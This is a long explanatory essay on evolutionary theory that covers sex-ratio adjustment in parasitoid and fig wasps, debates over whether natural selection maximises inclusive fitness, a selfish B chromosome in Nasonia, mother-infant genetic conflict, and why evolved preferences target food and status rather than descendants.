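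The team checked this using a strain with red eyes, a recessive trait, so that the eye colour of a female's offspring identified their father. In two experiments they examined the offspring of 604 females from 124 mating groups and 551 females from 99 groups. They then tested how mothers allocate sons. As predicted, a mother laid relatively more sons in a fresh pupa if another female had already used the pupa beside it, and relatively more in a used pupa if she had a fresh one available for her daughters.

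To produce the best proportion of sons, a mother would need to know how many other females are laying in her patch. In *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, Shuker and West (2004) found that *Nasonia* mothers respond mainly to eggs others have already laid and less to the other females. Even when several females are on a patch together, each relies on cues that normally come from females visiting at different times. They suggest this may explain some of the variation in the species' sex ratios.

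Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues (2008), in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, used genetic markers to work out which mother had laid which eggs in the wild. A mother's proportion of sons on a given pupa depended on how many eggs she laid there relative to other mothers. It did not depend directly on the number of mothers in the patch, even though this is the *n* of Hamilton's formula. Her relatedness to her mate and to the other mothers also made no difference, although more elaborate versions of the theory predict that both matter. A companion study by Grillenberger, Koevoets and colleagues, *Genetic structure of natural Nasonia vitripennis populations*, genotyped more than 3,500 wasps from the Netherlands and Germany to check the theory's assumptions.

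Some wasps do adjust their sex ratio according to kinship. Gardner and Hardy analysed 123 broods of *Goniozus nephantidis*, in which experimenters had kept between one and eight mothers together. Groups of unrelated mothers produced about 40% sons, while groups of sisters, like lone mothers, produced about 10%. These averages closely fit the theory, which predicts that sisters should produce at most a quarter of the proportion of sons that unrelated mothers do. But the best version of the model explained only 9% of the variation between broods, and it assumed no inbreeding, which is unlikely for this species. When the assumed inbreeding coefficient (*F*) was above 0.35, the model's predictions were worse than guessing the overall average for every brood.

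### Three per cent sons

Mothers of *Sclerodermus harmandi*, a wasp about three millimetres long, attack beetle larvae in groups. They paralyse a larva together, lay their eggs on it and then look after one another's young. In *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2014) gave 220 larvae to groups of up to eight females and obtained 110 broods whose adults they could sex. Only 3.2% of the offspring were male. The proportion rose with the number of mothers, as theory predicts, but only slightly. The wasp formula gives 42% males for eight unrelated mothers. Mothers averaged about 0.8 sons each in groups of every size, but had fewer daughters each in larger groups.

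Tang and colleagues suggest that daughters are worth more in this species because they help one another. On the largest larvae, over a third of a gram, a female produced the most offspring when she worked in a group of eight. A mother with many daughters may therefore be giving each of them useful partners. However, Lehtonen and colleagues report that in a later mathematical model, the effect was much too small to explain the bias.

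Their own explanation is that a few mothers monopolise the production of sons. Genetic tests on *Sclerodermus* broods had shown that larger or earlier-laying mothers produce most of the surviving males, although all the mothers produce daughters. Lehtonen and colleagues describe two ways in which this could happen. To take a group of eight with two dominant mothers, and leaving out the small correction for wasps:

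- If no mother knows her rank when she lays, each should lay about 31% sons. The dominant mothers then kill the sons of the other six, and 10% of the surviving brood is male.
- If the mothers do know their rank, the six subordinates should lay only daughters and the two dominants only sons, which makes 25% of the brood male.

The first result is close to the 7% to 10% found in other studies of the genus, but well above 3.2%. Sexing the eggs soon after laying could distinguish the two accounts. Mothers sometimes eat eggs and larvae, but nobody has shown that they single out males. Tang and colleagues doubted that infanticide was common because the death rate did not rise with the number of mothers.

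A similar puzzle in *Melittobia* wasps has a better answer. According to *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, lone mothers in several species produce about 2% sons, and this hardly changes when other mothers join them. Lehtonen and colleagues consider the puzzle solved because a female that has never left the place where she hatched will usually share a patch with close relatives, and selection then favours very few sons. The laboratory mothers had never left their hatching place, and they produced as few sons as if the females around them were kin.

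In both cases the number of mothers predicted the sex ratio poorly. The modellers had to add facts about dominance or dispersal that nobody could have deduced from the formula. These additions may well be right, but the modellers made them after seeing that the formula didn't fit the data.

### Sons first

Greeff and Kjellberg argue that biologists have exaggerated the fit even in fig wasps. One of their arguments, taken from the biologist Steven Orzack, is that Hamilton's model predicts what each mother does, but most studies count the offspring of a whole fig. As with the dung flies' average copulation time, the combined figure can be close to the prediction even when individuals are far from it. The sex ratios of fig wasp broods usually vary more than they would if the sex of each egg were determined independently at random. This suggests that mothers differ from one another or that the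 models omit something important. Nobody has tested whether the differences in fig wasps are heritable.

Experiments on the mechanism show that fig wasps lay mostly sons at first and mostly daughters afterwards. Researchers have killed fig wasps while they were laying, using hot water, ether or poison. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) did this with five species in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*. Mothers killed after an hour had produced between 66% and 70% sons, compared with 14% to 21% for mothers that lived out their lives.

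This habit can raise the proportion of sons in a crowded fig even if no mother detects the others. In an invented example, each mother carries 150 eggs and lays 20 sons before any daughters, and a fig has room for 200 eggs. A lone mother lays all 150, and 13% are sons. Two mothers have room for 100 eggs each, so each lays 20 sons and 80 daughters, which is 20% sons. Three mothers have room for about 67 each, which gives 30%. At *F* = 0.2 the formula gives 21% for two mothers and 29% for three, so these wasps match it well even though each mother behaves the same way however many others are present.

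Real wasps show signs of this. Greeff and Kjellberg found 12 species in which each mother had fewer daughters when she shared a fig with another mother, while the number of her sons stayed the same or fell by less. Wang and colleagues conclude that crowding accounts for the whole change in sex ratio in their five species, and that mothers do not adjust the ratio.

That conclusion does not hold for every fig wasp. In 13 species, a mother sharing a fig had *more* sons than a lone mother did, which crowding alone cannot explain. Three species appear in both groups, depending on the study, and most papers do not give the raw counts needed for a statistical test. Experimenters have put two females into a fig after cutting off one's ovipositor or irradiating her, so that only the other could produce young. The fertile female still laid extra sons. In one of these species, she did so when her companion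 entered within half an hour but not when it entered four hours later. Females of *Ceratosolen galili* lay extra sons even when their companion belongs to a different species, whose daughters are not suitable mates for those sons.

Greeff and Kjellberg also warn that a passive response does not rule out a role for selection. Laying sons first helps a mother who arrives late or has little room, since a mother with a small share of the brood should produce relatively more sons. The habit occurs in three groups of fig wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago, while many other wasps and their relatives lay in the opposite order. Selection may therefore have shaped the order of laying, which would in turn produce the sex ratio.

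### Large gains and small ones

Greeff and Kjellberg's fitness calculations show why selection might produce a rule that is only roughly right. They begin with a population in which every mother lays 50% sons, with *F* at 0.2. A lone mother's sons can mate only with their sisters, so her fitness is proportional to the number of her daughters. If she lays 10% sons, she has 90 daughters from 100 eggs instead of 50, an advantage of 80%. A mother who always lays 3/14 sons gains 57% when alone and 23% when she shares a fig with one other. These advantages are large, and none of them requires her to know how many mothers are present.

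Once every mother produces 3/14 sons, a mother has less to gain by adjusting her proportion of sons to the number of mothers in her fig. On the same assumptions, a mother who drops to 10% sons when she is alone does about 15% better than the rest. If she shares a fig with three others and raises her proportion to the formula's 32%, she gains about 5%, but figs with four mothers are uncommon in such a population. With one companion she gains nothing, because 3/14 is already the stable value. Selection can act on differences of this size, but they are much smaller than the advantage of having a biased sex ratio at all.

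Laying exactly the best number of sons matters even less. A mother with 210 eggs and one companion should lay 45 sons, but any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9% of the best possible fitness. Fig wasp populations are large enough for selection to remove even smaller disadvantages if conditions stay the same, but conditions change, and a wasp that cannot know them in advance has no fixed number to approach. The best number falls to 44 if her companion lays 50 sons among 199 eggs, and rises to 46 if she herself has 10% more eggs than usual.

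Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that local mate competition explains why fig wasps have so many more daughters than sons, but that there is only weak evidence that the sex ratio is precisely adjusted to the number of mothers. No species in their review both meets the standard formula's assumptions and matches its predictions. They discuss eleven possible reasons why crowded figs contain fewer sons than the formula predicts, including unequal clutches and higher death rates among male larvae, and dismiss only four as unlikely. Choosing among the rest will require data on individual mothers.

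Their harshest judgement is about the formula, and the broader prediction still holds. Hamilton's reasoning predicts a strong female bias because brothers compete for mates, and dozens of species show this bias. It also usually predicts the direction in which the bias changes, and for two mothers it comes close to the average amount. It does not show whether a mother counts the other mothers, smells their eggs, or lays her sons first and runs out of room. Most models of local mate competition predict similar sex ratios, so a match in direction is poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

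The mechanism matters most in conditions that the wasps rarely encounter. If ten mothers enter one fig, the formula predicts slightly fewer sons than daughters. In the invented example, each mother would have room for only 20 eggs, all of which would be sons. When researchers put unnaturally large numbers of mothers into real figs, the broods contain more sons than daughters.

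## Does natural selection make organisms maximise anything?

Hamilton's formula predicts that two wasp mothers sharing a patch will each lay about 25 sons in every 100 eggs, although both would have more descendants if each laid 5 sons per 100. Selection therefore does not simply raise the number of descendants organisms leave. Many biologists still describe organisms as maximisers, and theorists have argued since the 1960s about what, if anything, selection maximises.

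### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. In *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, Van Cleve (2023) states the theorem as an equality between the increase in a population's mean fitness and the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average and cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness can never fall.

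The invented mice behave this way. Brown mice average 1.1 offspring and grey mice 1.0, so when half the mice are brown, the population averages 1.05, with a variance of 0.0025. In the next generation, 52.4% are brown and the average rises to 1.0524. The increase of 0.0024 is the variance divided by the old average. The short statement of the theorem leaves out this division.

Now suppose that the mice have only enough food for a constant population. The average mouse must then leave exactly one surviving offspring in every generation, so mean fitness cannot rise. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) uses this puzzle to explain George Price's 1972 interpretation, in which Fisher's variance is only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from the shift in numbers between types while everything else stays fixed. The rest comes from changes in the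 environment, which includes the other members of the population, and here it exactly cancels the first part. A brown mouse among grey ones has easy competition and leaves about 1.1 surviving offspring, but once every mouse is brown, it leaves one.

On this reading the theorem is true, but it does not imply that populations become fitter overall or that selection brings them to maximum fitness.

### How selection can lower average fitness

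The environmental part can also outweigh the part that Fisher's theorem describes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the study of cooperation, two individuals each either cooperate or defect. Suppose that these payoffs are numbers of offspring:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator receives | 3 | 0 |
| Defector receives | 5 | 1 |

If partners meet at random and a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 3*p* and a defector averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defectors are ahead by 1 + *p* whatever the value of *p*, so they spread until no cooperators remain. The population's average payoff is

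*p*(3*p*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

which falls steadily from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 1, when everyone defects.

A single generation shows how this fits with Fisher's theorem. At 90% cooperators, the average payoff is 2.7 for a cooperator, 4.6 for a defector and 2.89 for the population. If offspring behave like their parents, 84% of the next generation cooperate. Had the two types kept their old payoffs, the shift towards the more successful type would have raised the population average from 2.89 to 3.00, the increase that the theorem gives. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, so both payoffs fall and the average drops to 2.82.

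Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. The hawks and doves were also under this kind of selection. Their stable mixture gives each animal an average payoff of 6.25, whereas a population of only doves would average 15.

Selection can lower the average number of offspring even when relatives interact. Lehmann and Rousset show that in Hamilton's model a trait spreads if *rb* − *c* is positive, but the average rises only if *b* − *c* is also positive. Suppose a selfish trait gives its bearer one more offspring and its neighbours three fewer, with a relatedness of 0.25. The bearer's gain of 1 exceeds the neighbours' loss weighted by relatedness (0.25 × 3 = 0.75), so the trait spreads, although each selfish act leaves the population with two fewer offspring.

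Chance, mutation and recombination impose further limits. Random drift can spread a slightly harmful variant through a small population, and Van Cleve notes that, according to the neutral theory of molecular evolution, many mutations spread or disappear through drift because selection barely affects them. Mutation keeps introducing harmful variants. Recombination, which shuffles the genes an individual received from its two parents, can separate genes that worked well together, so mean fitness may fall even when individuals do not interact.

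Some of the genetic obstacles may be temporary. In the sickle-cell case, a new variant that gave the same benefit whether carried in one copy or two would spread and remove the obstacle. Van Cleve describes work by Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others, who found that, in the long run, the populations that can resist every new mutation are those that have reached an evolutionarily stable strategy. This result assumes that mutations are rare enough for each one to spread or disappear before the next arrives.

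A stable strategy can be bad for everyone, as universal defection is. But a defector surrounded by defectors does as well as it can, since cooperating would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. So perhaps each individual maximises something, given what the others do.

### What individuals appear to maximise

Alan Grafen, who named the phenotypic gambit, has tried to prove a claim of this kind. *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) connects the mathematics of gene frequencies with that of a decision-maker choosing the best of several options. He concludes that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of greater inclusive fitness, and that if no feasible mutation can spread, every individual acts so as to maximise its own inclusive fitness. He does not claim that the population's average inclusive fitness rises.

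The proof assumes that all individuals face the same set of problems, that an action's effects depend only on the individual performing it, and that fitness does not depend on frequency. It also assumes additivity, meaning that an act of help is worth the same to the recipient whatever anyone else does. Grafen grants that additivity is often unrealistic. Two helpers may achieve more than twice as much as one, or much less.

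The prisoner's dilemma is not additive. A partner's cooperation gives a defector 4 extra offspring, and cooperating with a defector costs 1. If these effects added up, two cooperators would each have 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 offspring, but they have only 3. Suppose that partners tend to be relatives, with *r* = 0.3. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation will spread because *rb* = 1.2 exceeds *c* = 1. But a rare cooperator has a 0.3 chance of meeting another and averages 0.9 offspring, while a defector averages 1, so cooperation dies out. Cooperation spreads when rare only if *r* exceeds one third, and takes over completely only if *r* exceeds one half. To predict the outcome, a biologist would therefore need to know how common cooperators already are.

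Lehmann and Rousset object that effects are usually not additive when individuals interact. In their model, an individual sacrifices itself with probability *z*, and its neighbour does so with probability *z*′. The individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − *z*)(1 + *az*′), where *a* is the benefit of having a self-sacrificing neighbour. If *a* is 5 and relatedness is 0.5, selection leads to *z* = 0.2, although the population would produce the most offspring at *z* = 0.4. The expression (1 − *z*)√(1 + 5*z*) does reach its maximum at 0.2, but it is not the number of offspring of the individual, its neighbour or the pair. (The article prints a logarithmic version with one sign reversed.) We can always say that the animals behave as if they were maximising this expression, but we learn nothing new about them by doing so.

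Lehmann and Rousset also doubt part of Grafen's proof, which deals with what happens when a single individual changes its behaviour. A gene that changes one carrier's behaviour would also change the behaviour of relatives who carry it, and they suspect that the proof leaves out this effect. They do accept that individuals can look like maximisers in traits that do not involve social interaction, such as a spider's web or an animal's immune system, as long as genetic constraints do not interfere.

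In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) looked for a goal that would describe social behaviour in general. They modelled a population spread over many patches, each with the same number of adults. Some offspring stay, others migrate, and all compete for places in the patch where they end up. The team asked what goal individuals would appear to pursue once no mutant could invade the population. Two goals suggested by earlier theorists did not work in general, and the team found no simple goal that did. Such a goal is hard to find because a mutant gene's success depends on its average performance over many generations of carriers, who live among varying numbers of relatives, and no single individual controls that average.

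The team did find a general goal for cases in which selection is weak, meaning that competing variants differ only slightly in fitness. This happens when the behaviour matters little or when a mutant seldom behaves differently from everyone else. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain why weak selection makes the failure of additivity less serious. Suppose animals play the prisoner's dilemma on many occasions, and a mutant cooperates on 1% of them. Even if its partner carries the same mutation, both cooperate on only one occasion in 10,000, so the offspring lost when two cooperators meet hardly affect the result. With *r* = 0.3, Hamilton's rule now gives the right answer, and cooperation begins to spread. As cooperation becomes more common, its cost rises and its benefit falls, until the two sides of the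 rule balance with everyone cooperating about 15% of the time. With the same payoffs and relatedness, animals that had to cooperate always or never would all end up defecting.

In the patch model, under weak selection, individuals behave as if they valued a mixture of their own payoff, the payoff the group would receive if everyone acted as they do, and their advantage over local rivals. In a working version of their paper, Lehmann and colleagues call the second concern "Kantian morality". Local rivalry matters because neighbours' offspring compete for the same places. If rivalry is ignored, an animal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave a weight of 0.7 to its own payoff and 0.3 to the payoff if both partners acted alike would also choose to cooperate about 15% of the time.

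The critics later moved closer to Grafen's position. Lehmann and Rousset, in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, show that under weak selection each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness when the others do too. They call this a first-order approximation, meaning it ignores the small effects of two small changes acting together.

Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness is an approximation, and that counting offspring predicts gene frequencies correctly in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness mostly on practical grounds. An animal's number of offspring depends partly on how much its relatives help it, which it cannot control. To predict from offspring counts whether helping would spread, field biologists would also need to know which animals carried the genes for helping, since the relatives who benefit may carry them without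 having had a chance to help. To apply Hamilton's rule, they need only see who helps and estimate *r*, *b* and *c*.

The approximation is safest when effects are additive. Levin and Grafen think this is often reasonable for effects on the number of young, whereas effects on survival are more likely to multiply. The approximation should still work for non-additive effects if mutants rarely act differently from non-mutants, which Levin and Grafen expect in populations close to equilibrium. They recommend caution after a recent change in the environment, or if interacting animals clearly tend to show the same unusual behaviour at the same time. They think bacteria may be especially likely to behave this way because a single gene is more likely to control their behaviour.

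Levin and Grafen also concede that biologists test hypotheses about social behaviour by assuming that animals maximise inclusive fitness, and can seldom test the assumption itself because they rarely have the necessary genetic information. The long record of successful predictions suggests that the approximation is a good one, but does not establish that anything reaches a maximum.

### "Folk" inclusive fitness

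Biologists who agree that organisms maximise inclusive fitness disagree about which offspring to count. In 1964 Hamilton began with an individual's offspring, "stripped" away the part due to its social environment, and then added its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Many biologists skip the stripping and count all of an individual's own offspring. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The strategic reference gene*, defend this version, which they call folk inclusive fitness, as the quantity that individuals evolve to maximise. Jennions points out in a press release, *Organisms aim to maximize inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* (2019), that nobody could understand the evolution of a queen bee without considering the help her workers provide.

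The two later extended the objection with co-authors. A termite queen cannot reproduce without workers, so if we strip away all the offspring she has because of them, her fitness is zero and selection should never favour becoming a queen. They also imagined the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on a shore, able to save only one of his two drowning children. If he had raised one without help and the other with it, stripping would seem to imply that he should save the first, which is absurd.

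Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton's definition has neither consequence. It excludes only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average, so it still counts the help that everyone normally receives. They consider what would happen if the queen and a worker exchanged roles. If the breeder has *f* offspring and the two are related by one half, the queen would lose *f* and gain *f*/2, so she does better to remain queen. Haldane would lose the same amount by abandoning either child.

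Wild and West then argue that the folk definition counts some offspring twice. Consider a gene that makes an animal give up *c* offspring so that its full siblings have *b* more in total. Each sibling carries the gene with probability one half, so on average the animal receives *b*/2 in help. The folk definition counts this help and adds another *b*/2 for the help that the animal gives. The total change is *b* − *c*, but the gene spreads only if *b*/2 exceeds *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, the folk total rises by 1, but the gene declines.

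Fromhage and Jennions had recognised the double counting and proposed correcting it by comparing an animal's total with what it would have been if that animal alone had acted differently. The siblings' help is the same in both cases, so the difference is *b*/2 − *c*. Wild and West regard this as two errors cancelling, and prefer to begin with a quantity that the individual controls.

Their argument about Hamilton's definition is stronger, but the dispute makes little difference to predictions about a particular choice. If an animal receives the same help whatever it does, including that help cannot change which option is best. The double counting causes trouble when a biologist compares the totals for animals with the gene to those for animals without it. Wild and West also find that a published application of the folk definition relies on weak selection, just as an inclusive fitness analysis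 of the same problem does.

### A chromosome that eliminates the others

All these results treat an individual as having a single fitness, but different parts of its genome can reach later generations by different routes. Some males of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* carry an extra chromosome called paternal sex ratio (PSR). It contains nothing the wasp needs and normally passes from father to son in sperm.

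A fertilised wasp egg normally becomes a daughter. *Genome Silencing and Elimination* (Aldrich and Ferree, 2017) describes how PSR changes this. Soon after fertilisation, the father's other chromosomes copy themselves as usual but then condense into a compact mass. They fail to separate into individual chromosomes at the first cell division, and the embryo loses them. Losing half the genome would kill most animals, but a wasp with a single set of chromosomes normally develops as a male, so the embryo becomes a son with its mother's chromosomes and PSR.

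Abnormal chemical marks spread over the father's chromosomes before those chromosomes disappear. PSR lacks two of these marks, which may explain how it survives, but researchers do not know how it avoids them.

Suppose that a female lays 40 eggs and fertilises 34. With an ordinary mate she has 34 daughters, each carrying all of his chromosomes. With a PSR male she has 40 sons, and about 34 of them carry PSR but none of his other chromosomes. He has as many surviving offspring as before, but passes on almost none of his other genes. A biologist who knew the sex ratio that best served the mother would predict mostly daughters, when in fact all the offspring are sons. Considering only the transmission of PSR would give the correct prediction.

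*A male-transmitted B chromosome undergoes strong meiotic drag in females* (Ferree, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conversion succeeds in more than 99% of eggs fertilised by PSR-carrying sperm. In some wild populations near the Great Salt Lake in Utah, PSR reaches a frequency of up to 11%. PSR still depends on females to lay eggs, but the broods it converts produce no females.

To see what would happen if PSR were in a female, the team injected male pupae with RNA that silenced *haploidizer*, a gene on PSR that is needed to eliminate the other chromosomes. Some of these males then had daughters carrying PSR. The daughters were as large, long-lived and fertile as ordinary females, but they passed PSR to only 22% of their offspring. Experiments in fruit flies suggest that an unpaired chromosome should reach about half.

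Under the microscope, the team saw PSR drift away from the other chromosomes as the egg entered meiosis, the divisions that halve the number of chromosomes. In 80 of 133 young embryos, one or both copies of PSR lay outside the nuclei. PSR is usually passed on through sperm, which male wasps make without meiosis, so it does not normally face this hazard. The team found no spindle fibres, which attach to chromosomes and move them, in mature eggs at this stage. They suspect that PSR drifts away because no fibres hold it in place, but they have not shown this.

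They also crossed PSR-carrying females with PSR-carrying males. They found two copies of PSR in 13 of 78 young embryos, close to the number expected, but in none of 171 adult males. Many of the larvae stopped developing, probably because two copies are lethal.

Poor transmission through females may help to keep PSR destructive. If a mutation disabled *haploidizer*, PSR would spare the father's other chromosomes and end up in his daughters, who would pass it on to fewer than a quarter of their young. A version that still eliminates the other chromosomes ends up in sons, who pass it on to nearly every egg they fertilise.

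### A mother, an infant and the infant's two sets of genes

Family members' evolutionary interests can also conflict, even when every gene has a fair chance of being passed on. Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, consider how long a mother should wait between births. A short interval lets her have more children, but a longer one gives the child she already has a better chance of surviving. They argue that infants evolved to delay the next pregnancy by suckling more intensely and waking more often at night.

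In an invented example, a longer interval between births raises the infant's expected number of surviving offspring by 0.04 and lowers that of its future siblings by 0.10. The mother is equally related to all her children, so the delay lowers her inclusive fitness. If the next child has a different father, the infant's relatedness to it is one quarter, and the weighted loss of 0.025 is smaller than the infant's gain of 0.04. Selection therefore favours genes that shorten the interval when they act in the mother and genes that lengthen it when they act in the infant. Because mother and infant both influence the interval, the result need not maximise the inclusive fitness of either.

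The loss also differs among the infant's own genes. A gene inherited from the mother has a one-half chance of being in the next child, so its loss from the delay is 0.05, which exceeds the gain. A gene inherited from the father has no chance of being in that child, so the delay causes it no loss. For most genes this makes no difference because they act the same way whichever parent they came from. But researchers have identified more than 315 human genes that are imprinted, meaning that their activity depends on the parent of origin. One of them, *IGF2*, promotes growth in the womb and is active only when it comes from the father. A child who inherits a broken copy grows poorly before birth if it came from the father, but normally if it came from the mother.

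Kotler and Haig report that imprinted genes also affect the timing of weaning and later childhood. Genes active when inherited from the father tend to slow development, and those active when inherited from the mother tend to speed it up. A conflict over the mother's time and care would produce this pattern, which is better evidence of such a conflict than night waking alone, since night waking could have many causes.

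### Why most genes pull the same way

Conflicts like these are exceptions. In animals with two parents, most genes have the same one-half chance of entering each egg or sperm, and they leave the body in the same eggs and sperm. So a gene can usually become more common only by helping the body reproduce or by helping relatives, and the same behaviour also favours genes on the other chromosomes.

Suppose a gene raises its own chance of transmission from 50% to 60% but reduces its carrier's offspring by 10%. It still gains, because 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54, which is more than 0.5. For genes on the other chromosomes, the figure falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so selection favours any mutation on those chromosomes that suppresses the first gene. Such a mutation could arise at many places in the genome. Levin and Grafen use an established phrase, the "parliament of the genes", for this tendency of the majority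 of genes to suppress the few that gain at their expense.

The genes in an individual never all have the same interests, even when the majority do. Grafen counts at least four patterns of inheritance in humans, including that of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell with genes of their own, which pass only from mothers to children. *The gene's-eye view, major transitions and the formal darwinism project* (2014) concludes that an individual has a definable fitness only to the extent that the interests of its genes coincide. They coincide almost completely for a male dung fly deciding when to leave a female, because the same sperm carry nearly all the genes he will pass on. The copulation time that fertilises the most eggs per minute is therefore best for nearly all of those genes.

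## Why do organisms want food, sex and status and not simply descendants?

People, presumably unlike dung flies, can want descendants, because they plan decades ahead and know where children come from. But they also want food, sex and the respect of their neighbours, and usually not as a means to having descendants.

Economists have found this puzzling. They often describe a person by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and assume the person picks the option with the highest expected number. If selection shaped this function, and only descendants matter in selection, the function should apparently count only descendants. Someone with such a function would still eat, knowing that people who starve have no children, but would have no reason to enjoy eating.

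### Whether to accept a meal

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, approach the puzzle through a single decision. An individual comes across an option, such as a meal that is risky to reach, and either accepts or rejects it. Accepting leads to success with probability *p* and rejecting with probability *q*, where success means living long enough to reproduce. The true benefit of accepting is

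*D* = *p* − *q*

and the individual should accept whenever *D* is above zero. Because *p* and *q* change from one occasion to the next, a fixed habit of always eating would not be best. The individual has to judge each case from signs such as a predator's tracks or the state of the season. From these it forms an estimate of *D*, which we can call *d*.

Success gives the individual 1 unit of utility and failure gives 0. The act of accepting may also bring some utility of its own, *y*, whatever happens afterwards. If *y* is zero, the individual wants only success and treats food as a means to it. If *y* is positive, it likes eating. It accepts when

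*d* + *y* > 0

A small change in *y* alters the decision only when the individual is almost undecided, which happens when *d* is close to −*y*. If accepting is on average the better choice in those cases, an individual with a slightly larger *y* would do better. If accepting is the worse choice, a smaller *y* would be an improvement. So the best *y* is the one at which the undecided cases really are evenly balanced:

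average of *D* when *d* = −*y* is 0

An individual that processes its information flawlessly does best with *y* = 0, which means wanting only success. When it judges the two options to be equal, they are equal on average, so this leads to the best choices its information allows. It still makes mistakes when the signs mislead it, but a taste for food would not reduce those mistakes.

For any other individual, *y* = 0 is best only if its errors happen to cancel out at the point where it is undecided. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an arbitrarily small change in circumstances can upset this coincidence, so a nonzero *y* is, in the mathematical sense, "generically" better.

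Suppose, using invented numbers, that an individual always underrates the benefit of eating by 0.1. A meal that would raise its chance of success by 0.05 seems to lower it by 0.05, so if it wants only success, it refuses. If it also values eating itself at *y* = 0.1, the total is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, and it eats. A meal that would lower its chance by 0.05 seems to lower it by 0.15, so the total is −0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05, and it refuses. With this added value, it makes the same choices as an individual that judges every meal correctly and wants only success.

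If the error later disappears but the taste remains, the individual correctly judges how harmful the meal is and still eats it, because −0.05 + 0.1 is above zero. It will knowingly accept any meal that lowers its chance of success by less than 0.1.

### Why selection doesn't simply correct the beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can remove the error, though removing the error would seem a better solution than adding a taste to offset it. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however long the chain of causes from carrots to healthy children. Inborn knowledge of that chain would be far more complicated. They estimate that a fairly complete account of basic grammar, some of which people seem to know from birth, would take a couple of dozen pages, while a summary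 of current knowledge of nutrition would take thousands.

Samuelson and Swinkels express this difficulty by assuming that the individual must interpret every sign by the same rule, even though some signs are more reliable than others. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, because an individual with the right rule for each situation would need no tastes for things like food, sex and status. They grant that a single rule is unrealistic, but defend it as a simple way to represent beliefs that are coarse compared with the variety of situations people face.

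Under this assumption, a taste usually offsets only part of the loss. In one of the paper's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the individual perceives it perfectly. *q* is always one third, but the individual's impression of it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the individual wants only success, it accepts whenever *p* exceeds this impression and succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, *y* = 1/3, raises that to 52.5%, whereas knowing *q* would raise it to 55.6%.

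### Strong desires and important things

People may not desire things in proportion to how much those things helped their ancestors reproduce. In the model, a desire for something only has to make up for the part of its reproductive value that the individual would otherwise overlook. A creature that wants sex and can work out which behaviour leads to it therefore does not need to enjoy courtship for its own sake.

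The desire also has to correct the individual's mistakes in cases where it is undecided, and these may differ from its average mistake. Suppose that a meal that seems to be worth *d* is really worth 0.1 + 0.5*d* on average. A typical meal that seems to be worth 0.6 is then worth only 0.4, so the individual overrates it. Yet the best *y* is 0.2, which makes the individual even keener to eat. It would have accepted the typical meal anyway, and the desire changes its choice only for meals that seem slightly harmful, which the individual underrates. In general, if the true benefit averages *a* + *bd*, the best *y* is *a*/*b*. This is large when *b* is small, meaning that the individual's estimates are a poor guide to the true benefit. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urge to blink is an example, since people seldom have good reason to think they should stop blinking.

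They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous on a single occasion, but almost everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp safely learns nothing about the danger, and over 1,000 crossings would have a 63% chance of being killed. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when people believe the swamp is safe.

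The evidence on snakes only partly supports this. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cite experiments in which monkeys showed no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learned to fear them after watching another monkey react fearfully. It was much harder to teach them to fear flowers. The monkeys seem to have inherited a readiness to learn the fear, not the fear itself.

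In the model, food can also be more tempting when it is in view. An ancestor deciding whether to hunt may have had good evidence about the dangers of that day's hunt. Its evidence that it could safely skip a meal was less reliable, because several years of plenty do not rule out a famine the next year. Selection might then favour a stronger urge to eat when food is already at hand, for example through discomfort at leaving it uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews away before dinner, and why a dieter who is certain of resisting rich food may still avoid seeing it.

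### Too few children to learn from

In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) explains that a creature trying to learn from experience which behaviour leads to offspring would run into a "small sample problem", because each individual has only a few offspring. If it could learn this way, it could perhaps manage without tastes for food, sex and status.

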